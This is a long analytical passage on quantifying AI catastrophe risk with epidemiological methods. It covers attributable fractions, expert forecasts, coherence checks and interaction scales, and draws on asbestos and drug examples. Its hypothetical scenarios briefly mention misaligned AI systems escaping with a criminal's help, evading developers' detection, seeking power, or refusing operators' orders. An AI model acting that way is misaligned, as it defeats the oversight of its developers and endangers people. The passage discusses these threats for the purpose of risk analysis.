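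Finally, the method has to be discovered in time. If 25 of the 60 catastrophes would happen before its discovery, it could prevent at most 35. Preventing those 35 would also depend on what developers did about systems they had already built. A better way to train new models doesn't fix old ones, and a developer may not be able to shut down an old model if somebody has copied its weights.

### Three versions in the running example

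To see how much these details matter, we can apply three versions of "solved" to the same 1,000 futures. The first is clean deletion, in which misalignment disappears and nothing else changes. The second is a method that works wherever developers use it but takes so long that developers skip it in the "M with R" futures. The third makes every system obedient to its operators. A negative number means that the change causes catastrophes:

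| Futures | Number | Prevented by clean deletion | Prevented by the costly method | Prevented by obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| M with R | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| M with U | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Other catastrophes | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Previously safe | 900 | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| **Net catastrophes prevented** | | **60** | **30** | **45** |
| **Total risk afterwards** | | **4%** | **7%** | **5.5%** |

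The attributable fraction is 60% under clean deletion, but the other two changes would reduce total risk by only 30% and 45%.

The six-month training method fails in the "M with R" futures, where misalignment does the most damage. Developers in those futures wouldn't spend three more months on testing, so it makes sense that they won't spend six months on a new training method. The figure of 30 catastrophes prevented is also a little high, because it's based on everyone in the "M" and "M with U" futures using the method. Some of those developers may be racing too, even though the race wasn't needed for the catastrophe. If hurried developers skipped the method in 5 of the 20 "M" futures, it would prevent 25 catastrophes.

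Clean deletion also cuts the benefit of ending the race from 50 catastrophes prevented to 20. With the costly method, ending the race still prevents 50, because all 30 of the "M with R" catastrophes remain. An analyst who assumed clean deletion might therefore advise a government to stop worrying about racing when an agreement to slow down was most needed.

The third version drops the assumption that none of the causes in the example ever prevents a catastrophe. Suppose that in 15 of the 900 safe futures, a general wants to use AI to take over a country but calls off the coup because the available systems are too unreliable. They might refuse an order or pursue some aim of their own halfway through. Obedient systems would carry out the coup. These 15 futures belong to Suzuki's "preventive" type, since they end in catastrophe only without misalignment. Schwartz and colleagues give the general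 rule of subtracting the preventive cases from the causal ones, which here leaves 60 − 15 = 45.

A net figure of 45 could also describe a method that prevented 45 catastrophes and caused none, but that method would call for different policies. With obedient systems, 55 catastrophes remain. Ten are accidents, 15 are the coups, and the other 30 all need misuse, including the 10 redundant ones, which misaligned systems can no longer cause. Stopping misuse as well, including the coups, would leave only the 10 accidents. A government that expected obedient systems would therefore have a strong reason to control who could give them orders. With systems that acted on good values, the 15 coups might never happen. If those systems also refused to help the terrorists in the 10 "U with R" futures, where hurried developers had skipped the usual safeguards, solving alignment would prevent 70 catastrophes,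 more than clean deletion does.

The three versions in the table have the same outcome in more than 95% of the futures. They differ only in the 30 futures where developers skip the costly method and the 15 where obedience makes a coup possible. But because catastrophes are rare in the example, these differences double the estimated benefit, from 30 to 60.

An analyst who doesn't know which version to expect could take an average. VanderWeele and Hernan defend this for surgery. A patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know how patients do on average, and a health service can't have its best surgeon perform every operation. Suppose an analyst gives clean deletion a 20% chance, the costly method 50% and obedience 30%. The expected number of catastrophes prevented is then:

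0.2 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 45 = 40.5

For surgery, researchers can find the weights by counting how many patients each surgeon treated. VanderWeele warns that an average is harder to interpret when nobody knows how common each version is. For AI, the weights are guesses about events that haven't happened, so it's better to publish the separate figures with the average. Otherwise, experts who forecast the risk "given that alignment is solved" may use different weights without realising it.

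### Versions of "no misuse" and "no racing"

The figure of 30 catastrophes prevented by removing misuse has the same problem. In that calculation, nobody deliberately uses AI to do harm or agrees to help a misaligned system. A more realistic change might be better safeguards against dangerous requests, which could stop the terrorists in the 10 "U" futures. In the 10 "U with R" futures, the developer would skip the new safeguards just as it skipped the old ones. In the 10 "M with U" futures, the misaligned system approaches the criminal, so there is no dangerous request to refuse. The safeguards would therefore prevent 10 of the 30 catastrophes.

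A police force that identified every terrorist and criminal in time could prevent all 30, but only with a lot of surveillance. If the government used that surveillance to seize power permanently in some futures that would otherwise have been safe, we would have to subtract those futures from the 30.

Removing racing prevents 50 catastrophes if every kind of racing stops. A treaty between AI companies could prevent 40 of them, the 30 "M with R" catastrophes and the 10 "U with R" ones, but it would not stop the army that rushed an early-warning system into service to keep up with a rival. If one reckless company refuses to sign, takes the lead while the others slow down, and causes a catastrophe in 10 futures that would otherwise have been safe, the treaty prevents a net 30.

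The choice between these versions can also reverse the order of priorities. Under clean removal, removing misalignment would prevent 60 catastrophes and removing racing would prevent 50. But a realistic treaty against racing would prevent 40, while an alignment method that hurried developers skipped would prevent only 30. Comparing the clean figure for one cause with a realistic figure for another would understate the relative importance of the second.

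### A template for stating the change

No description can remove every ambiguity. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* notes that arguably no exposure in epidemiology meets the consistency condition in the strictest sense. It recommends being explicit about which exposures and comparisons an estimate includes, and about how they are likely to differ. For AI risk, five questions cover most of the differences above. Here they are with answers for the costly alignment method, including some that the figure of 30 took for granted:

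| Question | Answer for the costly method |
|---|---|
| What changes? | Developers train AI systems with a method that removes misalignment but delays each release by six months. |
| By whom? | Each developer decides for itself, and developers skip the method in the "M with R" futures. |
| When? | The method is available before anyone builds a system that could cause a catastrophe. |
| To what level? | No misalignment remains in systems trained with the method, and systems trained without it are as dangerous as before. |
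| What may respond? | Nothing else. Companies don't race harder because they feel safer, and nobody finds the aligned systems more useful for a coup. |

Changing one answer can change the result. If a law required every developer to use the method, and the hurried ones applied it properly, the method would prevent 60 catastrophes.

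## Getting the probabilities from experts

Once we have described a change precisely, we know which probabilities we need. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so experts have to estimate these probabilities using their own judgement. The wording of the questions therefore matters a lot, because an expert may give different answers to two questions that sound the same.

### Sixteen risks

If we can leave each of four causes as it is or remove it, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and each has its own risk. In the running example, we can work out all 16 from the seven rows:

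| | A and R left | A removed | R removed | A and R removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **M and U left** | 10% | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| **U removed** | 7% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| **M removed** | 4% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| **M and U removed** | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

We need only five of these risks to calculate the attributable fractions: the current risk and the risk after removing each of the four causes on its own. We need the other 11 to work out how much removing several causes together would reduce the risk. The number of risks doubles with every cause we add, so five causes would give 32 and ten would give 1,024.

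### Three ways to ask

An analyst could ask an expert for all 16 risks. This requires no assumptions about how the causes combine, but small errors in the answers can hide the effect of a minor cause. Suppose that removing accidents really lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, and that each of the expert's answers may be wrong by one percentage point in either direction. The two answers could then imply anything from a fall of three points to a rise of one.

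The analyst could instead ask for the probabilities of the sufficient causes, which are the rows of the original table. There are only seven numbers, and each belongs to a scenario that other people can criticise. But experts may leave out rows they haven't thought of, and they may count redundant causes twice. If they are asked how likely it is that misalignment would be enough by itself, the correct answer is 3%, which includes the 10 futures in which misuse would also have been enough. The correct answer for misuse is 2%, which includes the same 10 futures. Adding the 6% from the four rows that need two causes gives a total of 11% instead of 10%. To avoid this double-counting, the analyst has to ask about the redundant futures separately.

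The quickest method is to ask experts for the five risks and assume that the causes act independently. Removing misalignment leaves 40% of the risk and removing misuse leaves 70%, so removing both should leave 10% × 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.8%, but the table gives 1%. Misuse is necessary for 30 of the original 100 catastrophes and for 30 of the 40 that remain without misalignment, so removing it after misalignment eliminates a larger share of the risk than independence would imply. For misalignment and racing, the shortcut gives the correct 2%, so checking only that pair would not reveal the error.

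A good model doesn't guarantee good numbers. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Two of the estimates were of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both were calculated by multiplying the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure, yet they differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

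Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts typically answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. With four causes, I would ask experts for the rows first, because people can argue about them. I would then ask for a few of the 16 risks directly to see whether they match.

### Why a conditional forecast isn't a causal effect

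The 16 risks describe what would happen if somebody removed a cause. Forecasting questions usually ask for something else, the probability of catastrophe *given* that a certain event happens. To see how different the two can be, take a separate invented example of 1,000 possible worlds. Half of them are "competent", with careful companies and capable governments. Alignment is solved in 80% of the competent worlds and 20% of the others:

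| Kind of world | Worlds | Risk | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, alignment solved | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| Competent, not solved | 100 | 6% | 6 |
| Less competent, alignment solved | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Less competent, not solved | 400 | 20% | 80 |

Catastrophe occurs in 18 of the 500 worlds with a solution (3.6%) and in 86 of the 500 worlds without one (17.2%). A forecaster who compares the two groups sees a gap of 13.6 percentage points.

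Solving alignment accounts for only part of the gap. If every world had a solution, the risk would be 2% in the competent half and 10% in the other half, an average of 6%. If no world had one, the risks would be 6% and 20%, an average of 13%. Solving alignment therefore reduces the risk by 7 points. The rest of the gap exists because worlds that solve alignment are mostly competent, and competent worlds are safer whether or not they solve it.

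This is the same confounding that biased Levin's formula, and it would distort the attributable fraction too. Total risk in the example is 104 catastrophes in 1,000 worlds, or 10.4%. Giving every world a solution would reduce it to 6%, so the attributable fraction of misalignment is 4.4 / 10.4 = 42%. An analyst who used the forecasters' 3.6% instead would get 65%. In Pearl's notation, 3.6% is P(catastrophe | solved) and 6% is P(catastrophe | do(solved)).

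Forecasters who answer 3.6% are reasoning correctly, because news that somebody had solved alignment would be evidence that we live in a competent world. To get the causal figure, the analyst can ask them for the risks in competent and less competent worlds separately, then average the two with equal weight, since each kind makes up 50% of all worlds. This removes the bias only if the experts have thought of everything that affects both the chance of a solution and the risk of catastrophe. For instance, if alignment turns out to be easy, a solution is more likely and unsolved alignment is less dangerous.

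LEAP's 2026 forecasts have the same limitation. The median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 was 8 points higher for rapid AI progress than for slow progress, but a law to slow AI down wouldn't necessarily lower the risk by 8 points. Progress might be slow because powerful AI is very hard to build, and a law wouldn't make it harder to build for someone who broke the law.

### The Conditional Trees study

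The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, has also studied conditional forecasts of AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and selected the most promising for a longer survey. The final outcome they asked about was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Eight superforecasters gave this an average probability of 0.25%, while 11 experts already concerned about AI risk gave it 16.8%.

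One question asked the experts and superforecasters how their risk estimates would change if nobody had built an aligned AGI by 2070. On average, the experts multiplied theirs by 1.5 and the superforecasters multiplied theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have lowered their estimates because they inferred that a world with no aligned AGI probably had no AGI at all. If so, the 0.8 is very weak evidence about the danger of failing to align an AGI that does exist.

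Another question concerned developers who shut down an expensive AI system because it had started seeking power. Doing so presumably makes people safer, but the superforecasters' average risk estimate rose by a factor of 2.4 because the event would also be evidence that dangerous systems exist. Reading that increase as a causal effect would imply that developers should leave such systems running.

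The study also shows that people can answer questions about 16 combinations. Seven superforecasters considered four events together:

- By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of things like bank accounts, elections or housing.
- By 2030, experts judge that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and fairly cheap.
- By 2050, AI systems unintentionally kill over a million people, and the world's response does little to prevent a repeat.
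- By 2050, developers shut down a power-seeking system.

Each of the four events either happens or doesn't, so there are 16 scenarios. The forecasters gave the probability of each scenario, totaling 100%, and the risk of extinction in each one. The spreadsheet showed them the total risk that their answers implied, which averaged 0.94%. The risk was 10.7 times that figure, or about 10%, if all four events happened, and 0.3 times that figure if none did. The researchers gave this task only to the superforecasters because it was laborious.

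In August 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened the project to the public. Its *Conditional Trees* (2024) series pairs the extinction question with each of four warning signs. These forecasts aren't the 16 risks that attribution needs, since the four events are warning signs and the researchers didn't restrict the questions to causal links. A forecast conditional on a policy would be closer, provided the forecasters imagine somebody imposing the policy on the world as it is. On its *About FRI* page, the Forecasting Research Institute lists conditional policy forecasts among its current work.

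### The unpacking effect

Breaking a question into parts can change the answer even when the parts cover the same event. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more likely. In one experiment, people judged the probability that a death in the United States was from cancer at 18%, from a heart attack at 22% and from other natural causes at 33%, which adds up to 73%. Other people judged the probability of death from any natural cause at only 58%.

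People may treat a list of causes as a hint from the researchers that those causes are important, but this doesn't seem to be the only reason their estimates add up to more than 100%. Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. Nobody could think that their own phone number was a hint, but the percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

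Considering the different ways an event could happen can raise even experienced people's estimates of its probability. In a 2012 experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches estimated the probability that a missing person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways this could have happened gave higher probabilities than the others.

The effect doesn't always appear. The psychologist Edward Wisniewski and colleagues found no general increase in people's estimates when they spelled out examples, and unrepresentative examples lowered the estimates. A survey that illustrated "misuse of AI" with a few very strange cases might get a lower figure than one that gave no examples.

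*Support Theory* also reports that people judge an event less likely when the alternative is spelled out. An expert who has just considered Cappelen and colleagues' four stories of how humanity survives may therefore give a lower probability of destruction than one who has considered four ways for AI to destroy humanity. Tversky and Koehler found a smaller effect when people judged frequencies, so it may help to ask "in how many of 1,000 futures?" instead of "how likely is it?"

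Splitting a cause into more scenarios can increase its share even if the answers are rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose an expert would give misalignment and misuse 5% each, but gives misalignment a total of 7% when the survey splits it into three scenarios. After rescaling, misalignment's share is 7/12, or 58%, instead of 50%. The 2021 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett named three misalignment scenarios out of five, which may have increased misalignment's share in the same way.

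The 73% for natural deaths is an error because each death belongs to exactly one of the three causes, so the parts should add up to the whole. But attributable fractions can overlap, so an expert who gives 60% for misalignment and 50% for racing may be consistent.

The analyst can't tell from the sum alone whether an expert has understood the overlap or overestimated each part, and should ask how much removing both causes would prevent. In the running example, the answer is 80%. An answer of 55% would contradict the expert's 60% for misalignment, unless the expert thinks that removing racing would cause new catastrophes.

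### Coherence checks

A set of answers is coherent if the numbers could all be true together. The simplest check is that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the probability of each warning sign by the risk of extinction given that sign, and asked forecasters to revise their answers if the result wasn't below their total risk. The forecasters' first answers often failed this check.

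One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut many people out of important services, and said that this would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. These answers put the probability of both the shutout and extinction at 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%. That is half of the forecaster's total extinction risk, so the answers are coherent despite the hundredfold increase. If the forecaster had given the shutout a 2% chance, the joint probability would have been 0.2%, twice the total risk, and the answers would have been incoherent.

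For the 16 risks, the analyst can also check whether removing one more cause ever increases the risk. A spreadsheet can compare all 32 pairs of combinations that differ by one cause. An increase isn't always a mistake, as the coups in the last section showed, but the expert should be able to describe the futures that account for it. If the expert has also given probabilities for the rows, the analyst can calculate the 16 risks from them and ask about any large differences.

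These checks have to use each person's own answers, because averages can look inconsistent even when each person is consistent. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports a survey of 42 people about catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. Asked directly, they gave an average risk of 23.2%. They also gave probabilities for six steps that would lead to such a catastrophe, and multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. For the 14 people who called themselves experts, the two figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The essay treats the similarity of the figures as a sign that people answered consistently.

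That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose one person gives two steps 90% each, for a risk of 81%, and another gives them 10% each, for a risk of 1%. Both are consistent, and their average risk is 41%, but multiplying their average answers of 50% for each step gives 25%. The survey's gap could come entirely from disagreements like this one, and a smaller gap could hide individual mistakes that cancel out.

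Respondents can also give coherent probabilities while interpreting the questions differently. Some assumed that no other existential catastrophe would happen first and others didn't, and they disagreed about what "aligned" meant. No calculation would reveal these differences, so the analyst has to ask respondents what they had in mind.

### Sensitivity checks

A sensitivity check changes an uncertain number to see whether the conclusion changes. In the running example, suppose we are unsure whether the "M with R" row should contain 20, 30 or 40 futures:

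| "M with R" futures | Total risk | M's fraction | R's fraction | U's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 56% | 44% | 33% |
| 30 | 10% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 11% | 64% | 55% | 27% |

The order of the causes doesn't change, so this number isn't worth a long argument unless somebody needs the exact fractions.

Whether extra testing would have caught the misalignment matters much more. Suppose some of the developers in the 20 "M" futures were racing, and would have found the misalignment with a few more months of testing. Those futures would then belong in the "M with R" row. Removing misalignment would still prevent 60 catastrophes, but removing racing would prevent more than 50. If more than 10 of the 20 futures moved, removing racing would prevent more catastrophes than removing misalignment, even though total risk and every label share stayed the same. An analyst with limited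 time should therefore ask experts how much extra testing would have helped.

The analyst should also recalculate the result with each expert left out in turn. In the Conditional Trees study, the superforecasters' average risk estimate rose by a factor of 13.4 if AI systems shut many people out of important services, and this was their most informative question about events by 2030. Nearly all of that rise came from the person with the hundredfold increase. The other seven hardly changed their estimates on average, with a factor of about 1.

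The same people can also change their answers. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in the main survey, but they had answered most of the questions two months earlier in about a minute each. For events by 2030, the correlation between their earlier and later conditional probabilities was only 0.2 (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). For later events, it was 0.92. Some questions had changed slightly, but an analyst who asked only once wouldn't know which answers were stable.

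When groups disagree as much as the experts and superforecasters did, the way the analyst combines their estimates can determine the result. Suppose the experts, who put the total risk at 16.8%, attribute 60% of it to misalignment, and the superforecasters, who put it at 0.25%, attribute 20%. Averaging the two fractions gives 40%. But if we average the groups' risks first and then calculate the fraction, we get 59%, because nearly all the risk in the average comes from the experts. Reporting each group's results separately is more informative.

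The choice between an average and a typical value matters too. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* concludes from its survey that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. A catastrophe in its model requires every step to happen, so one improbable step makes the risk low. The average risk can still be much higher. If there's a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 45%, the risk is probably below 3%, but the average is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 45% = 18.6%. An analyst who calculated attributable fractions only for the case where the risk is 1% would leave out almost all of the risk.

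## Measuring interaction on additive and multiplicative scales

Two causes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. If we hold the other causes fixed, we need only four of the 16 risks to measure how any two causes interact. We can measure an effect as the difference between two risks or as their ratio, and the same two causes may interact strongly by one measure and not at all by the other.

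### Two formulas

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, label the four risks with two digits that show whether each cause is present (1) or absent (0). The risk is r11 with both causes, r10 with only the first, r01 with only the second, and r00 with neither.

The first cause alone adds r10 − r00 to the risk, the second alone adds r01 − r00, and the two together add r11 − r00. Additive interaction is the amount by which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, in percentage points:

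(r11 − r00) − (r10 − r00) − (r01 − r00) = r11 − r10 − r01 + r00

Epidemiologists call this the interaction contrast. If it is positive, the two causes together add more risk than they would add separately.

For the multiplicative scale, we divide each risk by r00 to get a risk ratio (RR). Multiplicative interaction is the factor by which the joint ratio differs from the product of the separate ratios:

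RR11 / (RR10 × RR01) = (r11 × r00) / (r10 × r01)

A value of 1 means no interaction on this scale.

Many studies publish only ratios, but readers can still find the sign of the contrast. Dividing the contrast by r00 gives the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1

The size of the RERI is harder to interpret, because it depends on the baseline risk. In one of VanderWeele and Knol's examples, the risks for men are 2% with neither cause, 3% with either one alone and 6% with both. The risks for women are 1%, 2% and 5%. The contrast is 2 percentage points for both sexes, but the RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women.

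If two causes both affect the risk, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Saying that they "interact" without naming the scale therefore means little more than that both affect the risk.

### Asbestos and smoking

The best-known example comes from a 1979 study by Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman, who compared American insulation workers, many of whom smoked, with people who had not worked with asbestos. *Asbestos-Related Diseases* (1984), a report in the medical journal *JAMA*, reproduces their lung-cancer death rates per 100,000 man-years (one man-year is one man followed for one year):

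| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smokers** | 11 | 58 |
| **Smokers** | 123 | 602 |

Asbestos alone adds 47 deaths and smoking alone adds 112. If their effects were additive, the two together would add 159 deaths, but they add 591. The interaction contrast is 602 − 58 − 123 + 11 = 432 deaths, which is 72% of the death rate among smokers who worked with asbestos.

Asbestos and smoking show almost no interaction on the multiplicative scale. The published risk ratios are 5.2 for asbestos, 10.9 for smoking and 53.2 for both. Multiplying the first two gives 56.7, so the multiplicative interaction is 53.2 / 56.7 = 0.94.

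The evidence for a large additive interaction is much more secure than the evidence for near-perfect multiplication. Muscat et al. (1995) list 276 lung-cancer cases among the insulation workers, apparently with only 4 in people who had never smoked. If there had been 2 such cases, the rate for asbestos alone would have been about 29 and the multiplicative interaction about 1.9. If there had been 6, they would have been about 87 and 0.6. The additive interaction would have been over 400 deaths either way.

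Later research mostly agrees with both findings. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that a review of 31 datasets found a greater than additive joint effect in 30 of them and no overall departure from a multiplicative one. But the pattern varies between groups of workers. Safety+Health's *Smoking, asbestos exposure ups workers’ lung cancer death risk* describes a study in which asbestos alone raised the risk of dying from lung cancer 5.2-fold, as in 1979, but asbestos and smoking together raised it just over 28-fold, about half the earlier figure.

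### Misalignment and racing

In the running example, misalignment and racing also have effects that multiply. These are the four risks, with misuse and accidents left as they are:

| | Racing left | Racing removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment left** | 10% | 5% |
| **Misalignment removed** | 4% | 2% |

With neither cause, the risk is 2%. Misalignment alone multiplies it by 2.5, and racing alone multiplies it by 2. Together they multiply it by 5, which equals 2 × 2.5, so there is no multiplicative interaction.

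Misalignment alone adds 3 percentage points, racing alone adds 2, and the two together add 8. The interaction contrast is 10 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 3 points. These 3 points correspond to the 30 futures in 1,000 in which a hurried developer launches a misaligned system, so the catastrophe requires both causes.

Ending the race prevents 30 more catastrophes if misalignment is still a problem than if it isn't, because in some futures catastrophe requires both racing and misalignment. An analyst who looked only at the ratios might miss this difference, since racing doubles the risk whether or not we solve alignment.

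The contrast also measures the double-counting we found when we added the attributable fractions for misalignment and racing. For any two causes, the sum of the separate reductions in risk minus the joint reduction is r11 − r10 − r01 + r00.

The effects in the example multiply exactly because I chose the numbers, but some real processes would also produce this pattern. VanderWeele and Knol describe a cancer that develops in two independent stages, each with a 1% probability. One exposure raises the probability of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the probability of the second stage to 5%. The risk of cancer is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. The effects multiply exactly, even though neither exposure changes the other's effect on its own stage.

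An AI catastrophe might also require two stages, in which a system tries to escape and its developer misses the attempt. If misalignment affected only the first stage and racing only the second, and the stages were otherwise independent, the effects of misalignment and racing would multiply. But finding that the effects multiply wouldn't show that the catastrophe has these two stages, because other processes can produce the same four risks.

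### Misalignment and misuse

For misalignment and misuse, the results are the other way round:

| | Misuse left | Misuse removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Misalignment left** | 10% | 7% |
| **Misalignment removed** | 4% | 1% |

Misalignment alone adds 6 percentage points to the 1% baseline, misuse alone adds 3, and together they add 9. The interaction contrast is 10 − 7 − 4 + 1 = 0, so misalignment and misuse look like separate problems on the additive scale.

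Yet in 10 of the futures, a misaligned system escapes only because a criminal helps it. To see why these futures don't show up, we can work out what each kind of future adds to the contrast. A future counts as 1 in each of the four risks if it ends in catastrophe under that combination of causes, and as 0 if it doesn't:

| When the catastrophe happens | Futures | r11 − r10 − r01 + r00 |
|---|---|---|
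| Whenever misalignment is present | 50 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Whenever misuse is present | 20 | 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| Only if both are present | 10 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| If at least one is present | 10 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| With or without either | 10 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 |

The 10 futures in which catastrophe requires both causes add 10 to the contrast, and the 10 in which either cause alone is enough subtract 10. When neither cause ever prevents a catastrophe, the contrast always equals the number of futures of the first kind minus the number of the second.

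A contrast of zero therefore doesn't show that two causes act separately. If there were 20 redundant futures and still 10 in which catastrophe required both causes, the contrast would be negative, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that misalignment and misuse never combine.

The ratios are misleading in a different way. Misalignment multiplies the 1% baseline by 7 and misuse multiplies it by 4, but together they multiply it by only 10, not 28, so the multiplicative interaction is 10 / 28 = 0.36. Removing misalignment prevents 60 catastrophes whether or not misuse is still a problem, so the 0.36 doesn't mean that misuse makes misalignment less dangerous. Misalignment's ratio is smaller when misuse is present only because the 60 catastrophes are added to a baseline of 40 instead of 10.

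### A test for causes that need each other

VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification*, looked for patterns of risk that would prove that two causes sometimes act together. Their test uses three of the four risks:

r11 − r10 − r01 > 0

If the result is positive, at least one future ends in catastrophe when both causes are present but not when only one of them is. This is because each such future adds 1 to the total, and every other future adds zero or less. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* calls the existence of such a future a sufficient cause interaction, meaning that every set of causal pies that could explain the outcomes has a pie with both causes in it.

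For misalignment and racing, the test gives 10 − 5 − 4 = 1 percentage point. This proves that at least 10 of the 1,000 futures need both, although the true number is 30. For misalignment and misuse, the test gives 10 − 7 − 4 = −1 percentage point, so it misses the 10 futures that need both.

The test can miss futures that need both causes because it subtracts two other kinds of future. Redundant futures count as −1, as they do in the contrast. Futures that would end in catastrophe without either cause also count as −1, because the test adds them once in r11 and subtracts them in both r10 and r01. The result is 30 − 20 = 10 futures for misalignment and racing, and 10 − 10 − 10 = −10 for misalignment and misuse. A negative result is therefore no evidence that two causes act separately. VanderWeele and Robins describe their conditions as sufficient but not necessary.

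The test is also less likely to detect joint action when other causes create a lot of risk. Suppose another danger would cause a catastrophe in 20 more futures, regardless of misalignment and racing. The three risks would be 12%, 7% and 6%, and the test would give −1, even though catastrophe in 30 futures would still require both misalignment and racing.

If neither cause ever prevents a catastrophe, we can use the ordinary contrast, which detects more. For misalignment and racing, it is 3 points, and proves that at least 30 futures need both. Without that assumption, the contrast can be positive for another reason. Suppose we replace those 30 futures with 30 in which catastrophe happens only if *neither* cause is present. Perhaps careful companies slow down, a reckless one takes the lead, and its obedient AI systems carry out a coup. The four risks would then be:

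- 7% with both causes
- 5% with only misalignment
- 4% with only racing
- 5% with neither

The contrast is still 7 − 5 − 4 + 5 = 3 points, but there is no future in which catastrophe requires both causes. VanderWeele and Robins's test gives −2, so it does not falsely indicate that there is one.

With only risk ratios, a reader can run the test by checking whether the RERI is greater than 1. VanderWeele and Knol apply this to a study of diarrhoea. Compared with people who had neither infection, the risk was 2.63 times as high with rotavirus, 1.13 times as high with the parasite *Giardia*, and 10.72 times as high with both. The RERI is 7.96 (95% confidence interval 3.13 to 18.92), which is strong evidence that some people fell ill only because they had both. In the asbestos study, the RERI is about 38.

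A positive result doesn't mean that the two causes physically affect each other. The cancer with two independent stages also gives a positive result, since 0.10 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 0.03. Some people get that cancer only if they have both exposures, because each exposure completes a different stage. This may be all we need to know for prevention, since removing either exposure would keep them from getting the cancer.

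The four risks also have to reflect the causal effects of both causes, not just one. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that works better for people with a certain hair colour because hair colour is associated with a gene. A doctor could use hair colour to decide who gets the drug, but dyeing a patient's hair wouldn't make the drug work better. Similarly, misaligned systems might cause more harm at companies that race because those companies have careless managers. That would be a good reason to start alignment work there, but ending the race wouldn't make the managers careful.

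The test also needs more precise answers than experts on AI risk can probably give. If each estimate is off by up to one percentage point, the result for misalignment and racing could be anywhere from −2 to 4. The experts' descriptions of how a catastrophe would happen are probably better evidence that it needs two causes.

### Which scale to use for prevention

The case for the additive scale is stronger when deciding where to act. In the 1979 study, removing asbestos would prevent 479 lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years among smokers, about ten times the 47 it would prevent among non-smokers. The multiplicative scale makes protecting non-smokers look slightly more important, because asbestos multiplied their lung-cancer death rate by 5.2 and that of smokers by 4.9.

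VanderWeele and Knol make the same point with a drug example that has the same four percentages as our misalignment and racing example. The drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no multiplicative interaction. But if a hospital has only 100 doses, giving them all to the first group would cure 3 extra people, while giving them all to the second would cure 6.

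Relying on the ratios can be dangerous. People with a gene variant called factor V Leiden have about seven times the usual risk of blood clots in their veins. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk by roughly the same factor whether or not a woman has the variant, so they add about seven times as much absolute risk for a woman who has it. A doctor who looked only at the ratios could wrongly conclude that the variant doesn't matter when prescribing contraceptives.

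Many epidemiologists accept this argument. Thompson and Zhao (2020), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*, quote a 2007 reporting guideline that describes a consensus in favour of the additive scale for decisions about public health and treatment. However, VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% examined interaction or differences in effect between groups but only one reported an additive measure.

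This is partly a matter of convenience, since standard software gives the multiplicative measure automatically. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) suggest two further reasons. Many researchers have used case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't and usually provide ratios but not risks. Some also believe that multiplication reflects the underlying biology.

A better argument for ratios is that they may vary less from one population to another, which would make them easier to apply elsewhere. In a set of 125 meta-analyses, each combining several studies of the same question, results differed significantly between studies in 47% of the meta-analyses when researchers used risk differences and in 35% when they used odds ratios. VanderWeele and Knol caution that this may only mean that variation between studies is harder to detect on the ratio scale.

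Ratios could be useful for AI risk because experts disagree widely about the total. Suppose one expert gives the four risks for misalignment and racing as 10%, 5%, 4% and 2%, and another gives 1%, 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%. They agree on every ratio, so they may have similar views about how the two causes work. But the contrast is 3 percentage points for the first expert and 0.3 for the second, and ending the race would prevent ten times as much risk if the first expert is right. Comparing ratios therefore helps to locate the disagreement, but judging how much it matters for policy requires the differences.

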